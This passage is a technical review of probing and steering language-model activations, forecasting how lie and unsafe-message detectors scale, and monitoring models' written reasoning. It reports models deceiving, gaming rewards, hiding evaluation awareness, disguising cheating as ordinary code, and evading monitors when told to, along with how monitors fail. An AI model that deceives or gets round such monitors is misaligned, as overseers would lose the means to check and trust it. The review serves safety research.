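6. **Separate the target from its usual companions.** For deception, include true answers given under lying prompts and false answers that follow instructions. For evaluation awareness, include ordinary requests in the form of benchmark questions. Check the labels by reading answers, because a near-perfect score on labels that are a third wrong means the probe has found something else.
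7. **Put random directions through the same selection of layers.** Do this for every model. The trend should be visible in the margin over this control.
8. **Show the score at every layer before saying that a signal has moved.** Repeat the measurement on new prompts. If two distant layers are nearly tied, report both.

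## Representation engineering: reading and steering larger models

The studies of evaluation awareness used a simple probe, the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of prompt. Adding that difference to the activations while the model runs, known as steering, can change the model's behaviour. Successful steering shows that the model responds to the signal, while a probe's score shows only that the signal accompanies a behaviour. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined probing with steering and argued that a method of reading a model deserves more trust if it also allows control.

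Larger models tend to have truth directions that work on a wider range of statements. It is less clear whether larger models are harder to steer, because the relative strength of the steering differed between model sizes in the main comparisons.

### Finding a concept direction

To find a direction for honesty, a team writes pairs of prompts that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. It records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

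d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation vector for the honest prompts and μ₋ the average for the dishonest ones. To read a new text with activations h, the team calculates d · h. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of d:

h′ = h + αd

The dose, α, sets how strongly we steer the model, and a negative α steers it towards dishonesty. Suppose a model has two activations, which average (3, 1) for honest prompts and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, so d = (2, 0). A text with activations (1, 2) scores 2, the same as the average dishonest prompt. Adding d once moves it to (3, 2), which scores 6, the same as the average honest prompt.

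Zou and colleagues' own method needs almost no labels. They prompt the model to consider the amount of a concept, such as truthfulness, in a short text. They then record the activations at the last token, compute the differences between pairs of texts, and use the first principal component of those differences as the direction for the concept. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. Labels are needed only to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction means "true".

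### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used statements about cities, Spanish translations and the sizes of numbers that were simple enough for the models to very likely understand.

The clearest change with model size appeared in statements built from two opposite templates, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, activations grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two templates, so a direction taken from one template would rank the other's false statements above its true ones. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both templates.

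Probes also generalised better to new topics in the two larger models. After training only on number comparisons, every type of probe classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. To check that the probes weren't just detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on likely and unlikely text. These did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability don't match, such as negated ones. However, the study can't distinguish truth from common belief, and it covers only one model family.

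A similar progression occurred across the layers of the 13B model. Statements about cities and their negations separated along opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and finally along the same direction. The choice of layer can therefore distort this comparison too.

Zou and colleagues tested the chat versions of the same three models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under three ways of choosing. Ordinary scoring takes the answer the model gives the highest probability. In the next column, the model rates how truthful each answer is. The last column is for choosing the answer that scores highest along the truth direction, and it gives the range across three sets of example texts.

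| Model | Ordinary scoring | Model's own rating | Truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The direction beats ordinary scoring by at least 13 points at every size. Its accuracy is highest on the 70B model and lowest on the 13B one, so it doesn't rise steadily with size. The accuracy of the model's own rating does rise steadily, and the direction's average lead over it falls from 25 points at 7B to 9 at 70B. Much of what the direction reveals in the largest model can therefore be learned by asking the model.

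Zou and colleagues conclude that the low ordinary scores come largely from dishonesty, with models choosing answers they internally represent as false. The evidence does not establish this, because a model can assign high probability to the text of a common misconception whether or not it would label the misconception true when asked.

### Is one direction enough?

If a model has a single truth direction, a probe trained on plain statements should also work on their negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six topics. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance. Probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2 7B, four in Llama-2 13B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The newer 8B model matched the older 13B one, so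 training probably matters as well as size.

Better transfer doesn't prove that one direction holds the whole signal. According to Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that truth occupies several dimensions, even though the signal works for both plain and negated statements. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) finds that the difference-of-means direction strongly steers true-or-false answers, but that other directions, orthogonal to each other, can steer them too. Results from deception probes also hinted at several directions.

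In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) built detectors that can use several directions per layer and combine all the layers. On hallucinated answers in Llama 3.1 8B, their detector was 93.8% accurate, compared with 92.8% for ordinary logistic regression on the best single layer and 77.3% for Zou and colleagues' method. When detectors built for question answering were tested on more general hallucinations, theirs was 83.7% accurate, logistic regression 71.0% and Zou and colleagues' method 80.1%. Compared with logistic regression, the extra directions and layers therefore added little on familiar data and much more on unfamiliar data. Zou and colleagues' method, which needs almost no labels, was also more accurate than logistic regression on the unfamiliar data. These results don't establish whether larger models need fewer directions.

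### Weaker steering in larger models?

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that larger models are harder to steer. The researchers used contrastive activation addition, which computes the difference of means from a model's activations on questions paired with opposite answers. In one example, a user asks for help stealing money, and the model chooses between refusing and giving tips. In separate runs, the researchers added and subtracted the refusal direction at one layer at a time and recorded how much the model's choices changed.

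The largest change shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

It gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. Nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B, and the curve is almost flat from 13B to 70B. The exponential shape has little support, because the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three points.

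Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra layers in larger models weaken the effect of steering. But they scaled the steering vector to the average length of the direction vectors rather than to the length of the activations it had to move, so the steering may have been weaker relative to the activations in larger models. The study also covers only refusal, where safety training leaves little room to steer a model further in the desired direction.

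*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that steering for truthfulness scaled poorly beyond 7 billion parameters because larger models increasingly answered "I have no comments". But adding a few example answers to the prompt made steering useful in models with up to 65 billion parameters.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the steering dose on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Averaged over behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking, steering worked at doses up to about 2 on the smaller model and 6 on the larger. Both reached the same peak effect, and the larger model's dose-response curve looked like the smaller one's stretched along the dose axis. With curves like these, testing both models at a dose of 1 would make the larger one seem harder to steer.

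The evidence on side effects is mixed. As the dose increased, the smaller model's answers lost coherence much faster, but the larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded the coherence of both models' answers, including its own. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a dose of 2 hurt the larger model more. With directions built from 89 examples, its score fell by 8.4% while the smaller model's rose by 3.7%.

### Matching the dose

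The same α is a different push in each model because activation norms differ. A fair comparison sets the push as a share, c, of that norm:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Dividing d by its norm and multiplying by c‖h‖ gives a push whose length is a chosen fraction c of the activations' norm. Suppose activations have an average norm of 100 in a small model and 300 in a large one, and d has norms of 20 and 36. Adding d unscaled moves the small model's activations by 20% of their norm and the large model's by 12%. A 10% push has length 10 in the small model and 30 in the large one, so the team would multiply d by 0.5 in the small model and about 0.83 in the large one.

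Differences of this size occur in practice. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that adding the raw direction once moved activations by 12% to 27% of their norm in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This percentage did not rise or fall consistently with model size. Their directions represented concepts such as Paris, and they measured whether adding the direction made words about Paris more probable.

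With a fixed layer and raw doses, the effect appeared to rise steadily with model size. Wu and colleagues then matched the doses, chose each model's layer and dose on separate concepts, and measured the gain for Paris relative to Tokyo. The effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, from the smallest model to the largest. The fitted rise was 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. A moderate rise is still possible, but the effect differs between neighbouring models by far more than the fitted trend predicts. The interval comes from resampling concepts, not models, so it leaves out some uncertainty.

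Unmatched doses can therefore make steering seem easier in larger models, as in the raw Qwen3 results, or harder, as may have happened in Llama 2. Matching doses by activation norm removes one source of error, but the same share of the norm may not have the same effect everywhere. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model to 188 at layer 24. The pushes grew with the norm, and the researchers think the stronger push at layer 24 made the output incoherent.

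The range of doses matters too. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activation norms were between 244 and 391 in the layers tested, while direction norms were between 33 and 59. A push with c = 1 would have been about seven times the natural difference between the two kinds of input, so a push of natural size is closer to c = 0.14.

Rather than fixing the dose, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, suggests measuring the largest change in each behaviour that steering can produce without lowering any of three general benchmark scores by more than a set number of percentage points. Raj then tests the chosen dose on new data. With a limit of one point, only 37.5% of the chosen doses still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. All four of Raj's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't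 show how the results change with size, but running the same procedure on several sizes of one model family would give a much fairer comparison than using a single dose.

### Side effects and recovery

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models and found that the effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so that steering A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods at two model scales. At both scales, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more side effects.

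Large models may also recover from steering while it is still being applied. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models everyday questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions, it began by discussing standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer. It restarted and improved its response in 3.8% of answers, compared with under 1% for each of four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

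McKenzie and colleagues matched steering strengths by effect, choosing for each topic the strength that cut the average first-attempt score to 30 out of 100. They can't separate the effects of size from those of architecture or training. They also steered the 70B model 41% of the way through its layers and the others 48% to 62% of the way through, which gave the largest model more layers in which to recover.

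When the researchers gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. Off-topic text in the answer seems to be enough to trigger a restart, so the restarts aren't good evidence that the model detects interference with its activations.

### Predicting what a push will do

A larger model's response to steering may be easier to predict, even if it isn't stronger. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested this on three sizes of GPT-2 and ten tasks, including recognising toxicity and irony:

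1. They found the difference-of-means direction at every layer.
2. They added a small push along it before one layer and measured how much the model's final activations moved along the concept direction. They call this change, per unit of push, the gain at that layer.
3. They built a simplified copy of the model in which each layer is a linear map on only 32 dimensions. One dimension is the concept direction, and the other 31 cover the directions into which a push tends to spread.
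4. They used the copy to predict the gain at every layer and compared the predictions with the measurements.

The prediction for a push at layer k is a product of matrices:

gain at k ≈ v · A_last ··· A_(k+1) · b_k

Here b_k is the push after it passes through layer k, each A is the simplified version of one later layer, and v reads off the concept at the end.

The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains averaged 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 in the medium one and 0.995 in the large one. The improvement is striking because the copy had 32 dimensions for both the smallest and large models, even though the large model has 1,280 activations per token and the smallest has 768. But almost all of the improvement came between the medium and large models, and some individual tasks didn't follow the trend. All three models also have under a billion parameters.

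The result is compatible with Ali and colleagues' finding, because a model can respond weakly but predictably. Nettasinghe and Joseph distinguish predictability from ease of steering. Their linear copy describes the response to small pushes around particular prompts, whereas practical steering needs pushes large enough to change the answer. As pushes get larger, their effect typically peaks and then falls, which a linear model can't reproduce.

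Good predictions help a team decide where to push. Suppose the gain is 3 at one layer and 1 at another, and the team wants a total change of 1. The plan with the smallest sum of squared pushes makes each push proportional to its layer's gain, so the pushes are 0.3 and 0.1 and the sum is 0.1. Equal pushes of 0.25 give a sum of 0.125, and pushing only the weaker layer gives 1. On the large GPT-2, spreading the push equally over all layers often gave a sum two to five times that of the calculated plan, and pushing only the last layer frequently gave about ten times the calculated plan's sum.

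### Why a readable signal can be hard to use

The best direction for detection can be a poor direction for steering. In the earlier example with shared noise, the best probe subtracted 0.9 times the second activation. This improves detection, but steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second activation, which has nothing to do with hallucination.

Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction by using each to push LLaMA-2 toward labelling false translations as true, and true ones as false. They scaled each push so that, as measured by the probe, it turned an average false statement into an average true one. In the table, 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong label as it normally is in the right one. Each cell gives the result for false statements, then for true ones.

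| Source of the direction | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Number comparisons, both templates | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Number comparisons, both templates | Difference of means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
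| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

Logistic regression and difference of means classified the translations about equally well. In the 13B model, the logistic regression directions had almost no steering effect, but in the 70B model they steered almost as well as the difference-of-means directions. This could mean that directions that classify well become more useful for steering as models grow.

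Part of the change may come from the strength of the push, though. Under this scaling, a logistic regression push is shorter than a difference-of-means push whenever the two directions differ. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the logistic regression push is 30% as long. If the two directions are closer together in the 70B model, the logistic regression push would have been relatively stronger there.

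In the bottom row, by contrast, the difference between likely and unlikely text detected truth poorly overall but steered the 13B model fairly well, perhaps because true translations are nearly always more probable than false ones.

Other studies find the same gap between reading and steering. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that how well a direction separated the examples did not predict how well it steered. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that factual concepts were present in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but not aligned with the model's output, and steering had no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure to correct medical errors, consistent with the failed attempts to correct wrong trivia answers.

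Steering can also fail because the push is too weak. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe could read the truth perfectly in a model that never gave a rival truthful answers. Steering pushes of up to 8.6% of the activation norm produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. This rules out all but a tiny effect at the strengths tested, but stronger pushes might still work.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) brings reading and steering closer together by restricting linear probes to the directions that most influence later layers. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. Ordinary probes therefore gain a little accuracy from patterns that hardly affect what the model does. These patterns are good evidence as long as they accompany the behaviour, but the next model's training could break that link. A restricted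 probe might stay more accurate, and a team could test this by training both kinds on the current model's data and comparing how much accuracy each loses when the data changes.

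## Forecasting detection on a larger model

Suppose a detector of unsafe messages has an AUROC of 0.90 on a model with 10 billion parameters and 0.95 on one with 100 billion, and a team wants to forecast its AUROC on a model with a trillion. The forecast depends on which curve the team fits to the two results, and the most obvious curve soon gives values above 1, which are impossible for an AUROC.

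### A worked example

A straight line through the two AUROCs rises by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters. It reaches 1.00, the score of a perfect detector, at one trillion parameters and 1.05, which is impossible, at ten trillion.

The separation d′ has no upper limit, so it is safer to extrapolate. The earlier conversion formulas give a d′ of 1.81 on the smaller model and 2.33 on the larger, a gain of 0.51. The same gain again would give 2.84 at one trillion parameters, or an AUROC of about 0.978.

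| Parameters | AUROC, straight line | d′ | AUROC from d′ | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 billion | 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 2.84 | 0.978 | 70% |
| 10 trillion | 1.05 | 3.35 | 0.991 | 85% |

Suppose the trillion-parameter model receives a million messages, 100 of them unsafe. The detector catches 70 of the unsafe messages and flags 1% of the 999,900 safe ones, or about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read about 144 flagged messages to find each unsafe one. On the 10-billion-parameter model, the detector would catch 30 unsafe messages and still raise about 10,000 false alarms, because the team fixed the false positive rate. If the team could tolerate only 100 false alarms, it would need a false positive rate of 0.01%, and the detector would catch only 19 of the 100 unsafe messages even on the largest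 model.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- d′ rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters, including beyond the sizes tested. Two results can't confirm this.
- Both measured AUROCs are exact.
- The scores of safe and unsafe messages are normally distributed with equal spread at every model size. The figure for 100 false alarms depends on this most, because it concerns the extreme tail of the distribution.
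- The new model is a larger version of the other two, with similar training.
- The team trains a new detector by the same recipe, with enough labelled data, and sets a new threshold that flags exactly 1% of the safe messages.
- The unsafe messages are as hard to recognise as the ones in the test, and attackers don't adapt to the detector.
- One message in 10,000 is unsafe. If the target were the model's own errors or lies, this rate would change with the model, and the team would have to forecast it separately.

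Another reasonable curve gives nearly the same forecast at one trillion parameters. If the error (one minus AUROC) halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, as it did between the first two models, AUROC reaches 0.975 and the detector catches 67%. At ten trillion, the two forecasts differ more, at 80% and 85%.

### Holding out the largest model

A team with models of several sizes can test its curve by fitting it to the smaller models, writing down a forecast for the largest, and only then looking at the largest model's result.

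*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports AUROCs of 0.867, 0.906 and 0.940 for probes detecting false TruthfulQA answers on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A straight line fitted to these AUROCs would have forecast 0.988 for the 14-billion-parameter model, a line fitted to d′ 0.966, and a power law in the error 0.963. The actual AUROC was 0.960. The d′ and power-law forecasts were closer than the 0.940 obtained by assuming no change from the 4-billion-parameter model, but the straight-line forecast was not.

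The same test fails on LLaMA's detection of unusual banking requests. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC barely changed across the three smaller models, so a fit to d′ forecasts 0.90 for the 65-billion-parameter model. The actual AUROC was 0.951, which is about half as far from a perfect score as forecast. Lie detection can instead be worse than expected, as when the DYL probe did unusually badly on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the 31-model comparison.

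The held-out model should be larger than the models used to predict it by the same factor that the real forecast has to cover. Predicting a 14-billion-parameter model from one with 8 billion is a poor test of a tenfold forecast. For a proper test, the team in the worked example would have to predict its 100-billion-parameter result using only models with at most 10 billion parameters.

Forecasts of training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data, can reach much further. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to small models of particle physics data, then forecast the loss of five models trained later with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66%. Forecasts of a detector's AUROC are unlikely to be this accurate. Training directly reduces the loss, which is averaged over a huge number of predictions, but an AUROC often comes from a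 few hundred test cases and measures something that training doesn't directly aim at.

The choice of curve affects the forecast even for training loss. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute training runs and used them to forecast the loss of 112 high-compute runs. The best formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of that of the widely used Chinchilla formula. The team should therefore choose its curve before looking at the held-out result, because the result is no longer an independent test if the team uses it to select among curves.

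### Giving a range

In the worked example, the forecast for d′ is twice the value at 100 billion parameters, minus the value at 10 billion. Any error in the 100-billion value is therefore doubled in the forecast, so extra test cases are most useful at that size.

Suppose each AUROC has a margin of error of 0.02, which is typical for a test with a few hundred cases of each kind. The forecast d′ then has a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 3.4, and the detector could catch anywhere from 48% to 86% of unsafe messages at a 1% FPR. This range accounts only for sampling noise. If each tenfold increase brought half the gain of the one before, the detector would catch 60%, and if progress stopped altogether, it would catch 50%. Both figures fall inside the range, so the team couldn't rule out a plateau.

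A forecast that looks accurate in AUROC can also leave a wide range for the share of cases caught. Wu and Wei's forecasts were usually within 0.02 of the actual AUROC, but if the forecast is 0.95, an error of 0.02 either way means the detector could catch anywhere from 41% to 63% of cases at a 1% FPR.

The team should probably base the forecast's range on its own past errors. For each family it has tested, it can hold out the largest model, forecast that model's d′ from the smaller ones, and record the error in units of d′. The spread of these errors gives the range. It includes variation between individual models, which resampling the test cases misses. With only two or three families, the largest error so far is less misleading than a calculated 95% interval.

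Some changes could put the result far outside any range drawn around a trend. The Apollo probe fell to chance on lies about a secret, a much bigger drop than most changes linked to model size. Training a model against a detector can also teach it to hide what the detector looks for, a risk FAR.AI describes in *Avoiding AI Deception*. The team should treat such cases as separate scenarios, because widening the range to include them would make the forecast useless for ordinary upgrades.

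### Parameters or a capability index

Parameter count is the better axis when the next model is a larger member of the same family. The developer knows the count before training begins, so it can forecast detection early enough to act on the result. Outsiders often can't use this axis for frontier models. For example, Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count of Claude Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

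A capability index can include any model that people can test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) provides the best evidence for using one. In one test, it fitted curves to 47 weaker models and forecast how well 30 stronger ones would do on difficult tasks. Forecasts based on capability scores were much more accurate than those based on training compute or parameter count. The paper also included forecasts for models that didn't exist yet.

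*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to summarise each model's benchmark results as a few capability scores, then convert those scores into performance on a new task using an S-shaped logistic curve. The curve levels off below 100%, so it avoids the impossible values that a straight line produces. But these forecasts predict performance on one kind of test from performance on others. How easily a detector can read a model is a different kind of quantity and may follow capability less closely.

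An index also has two practical drawbacks. A model's score isn't known until after training, so an earlier forecast has to predict the score and then use it to predict detection, which combines the errors of both steps. The score can also rise because developers trained the model on tasks like those in the benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that such training makes performance look more predictable while mixing in effects of a model's release date.

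A team moving to a larger model in the same family should therefore forecast from parameter count, while a team switching families or using a closed model needs an index. A team that has both measures can make both forecasts, and if they disagree, its forecast range should cover both.

### Do open-model trends reach the frontier?

The open models may already have as many parameters as some frontier models. Dong and colleagues' probes for prompt injection worked about equally well on models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Training is a greater source of uncertainty than size, because frontier developers use their own data and methods, and their strongest models may hide things for reasons that don't apply to any open model.

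The best-known negative result is the poor performance of an Apollo-style probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported by Wang and colleagues (2025) in a study of ways to make models honest and detect their lies. The study covered 32 deliberately dishonest models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of November 2025*. Cooney and colleagues followed up the result with 31 open models. Wang and colleagues' result shows that a probe that works on open models can fail on a commercial one. It is weak evidence that stronger models are harder to read, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model in its range and many of the 31 open models are more capable.

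Among the frontier developers, Google has published the clearest accuracy measurements, in its work on Gemini probes, but they don't include a comparison across model sizes. OpenAI is investigating alternatives to reading the model's written reasoning, including activation monitoring, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Anthropic has described more uses of activations in its strongest models. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic includes a section on monitoring activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, describes the procedure:

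1. An automated pipeline picks out internal features linked to concepts such as deception, distress and gaming the reward. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler components without needing labels.
2. It regularly samples transcripts from training and flags those where a feature's activation is in the top 1%.
3. It groups the flagged transcripts and filters them for worrying behaviour.

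Flagging the top 1% of transcripts is a sensible way to decide which ones people should read. But the rule flags that 1% whether or not the model has done anything wrong, so the number flagged doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is or how much the pipeline misses.

Anthropic has also used activations to look for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, another set of notes on the same card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that this model's evaluation awareness was significant and not always stated. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals also indicated that it recognised some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

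*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from a more detailed procedure. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

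These percentages measure how often the procedure reports awareness, so they don't show how detectability is changing. An increase could mean that the newer model notices more tests, that the tests are easier to recognise, or that the investigator finds more evidence. Nobody can calculate an AUROC without transcripts in which the true answer is known. The 29% for Mythos Preview also isn't comparable with the other figures, because suspecting a test is a lower bar than letting the suspicion affect a choice. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

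*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that turns activations directly into text. The method starts with two copies of the subject model and trains one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so a description has to carry information about the original vector to earn a high reward.

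The method found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. They also applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the descriptions became more informative during training on all three models. This is encouraging for frontier models in general, but it compares stages of training rather than model sizes.

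These results make it unlikely that the internal states of frontier models have become unreadable, but they don't show whether a detector's accuracy still follows the trend in open models. The trend seems reasonably likely to hold for unsafe inputs, where the label doesn't depend on the subject model's beliefs. For deception, the forecast has to cover a new kind of case as well as a larger model, because researchers have no real examples of highly capable misaligned models to test on, as Cooney and colleagues note.

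A frontier developer could reduce this uncertainty with an exercise that Cooney and colleagues recommend. One group builds test cases in which the model tells lies of its own, and another tries to detect the lies without exceeding an agreed false positive rate. If the developer first used its smaller models to forecast the result, it would learn how far the trend extends.

### Written reasoning in larger models

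How well a text monitor works on a larger model depends heavily on what that model writes before its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two requirements for this text: legibility, meaning that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning that the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. On difficult benchmarks, the frontier models of the time did well on both. Emmons and colleagues intended the test for models' default behaviour, and say that models that deliberately evade monitoring need separate tests.

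A model's reasoning can be clear and complete without determining its answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested whether the reasoning determines the answer in 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the rest of the answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was using what it had written. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

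| Qwen3 model | Own steps correct up to the edit | Followed the edit | Solved two swaps without writing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| 1.7B | 93% | 85% | 23% |
| 4B | 96% | 91% | 46% |
| 8B | 89% | 94% | 45% |
| 14B | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their written steps. However, the smallest model in the table ignored the edit and recovered the right answer in only 3% of cases. Mostly it lost track of the boxes or gave no readable answer. The increase therefore looks more like growing skill at the task than growing reliance on the text. This would also explain why, across all 25 models, the share following the edit correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the steps.

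Xin tried to rule this out by counting only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. The share of these problems where the model followed the edit still rose from 44% on the smallest Qwen3 to nearly 100% on the largest. But a model can get the early swaps right and lose track later, so this control removes only part of the effect of skill.

A firmer result is that, on problems with four or more swaps, every model competent at the task scored at or near the 4% expected from guessing when it wrote no steps. With two swaps, larger models increasingly succeeded without writing. Xin uses this difference to explain why earlier studies, including *MonitorBench* (2026), found written reasoning less informative in more capable models. A model may not need to write out its reasoning when it can solve a problem internally, but it has to when the problem is too long for that,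 and a monitor can then read the reasoning.

The boundary between the two seems to have moved a long way in frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of maths problems that a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning, and expressed that difficulty as a length of time. OpenAI reports that the figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the increase is real, a model may solve a moderately difficult problem without leaving any written reasoning for a monitor to read.

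OpenAI compared the two models using tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. Some tests add a hint to a question, and the monitor must judge whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which method the model used, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the monitor's true positive rate with its true negative rate. In these tests, longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and monitors that can read the reasoning do much better than those that see only actions and final answers.

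Astra's reasoning was less useful to the monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less of it, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Astra's reasoning could also be vaguer, for example when it described a way of cheating on a coding task as ordinary code organisation. On one set of health questions, even when Astra reasoned at length, it justified an answer as if it had reached it independently, although the added information had influenced it. Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. But in one test Astra scored better only because it hid stolen figures less skilfully.

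These results come from models under no pressure to hide. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra was considerably better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are also from different generations, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

A team making a forecast must choose whether to compare models at the same length of reasoning or at the same effort setting. Comparing at the same length shows whether reasoning of a given length has become less informative. But users choose an effort setting, and a stronger model may write much less at the same setting. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the monitor did worse on almost every test. A team that relies on a text monitor should forecast both how long the next model's reasoning will be on the team's own tasks and how well the monitor will perform at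 each length.
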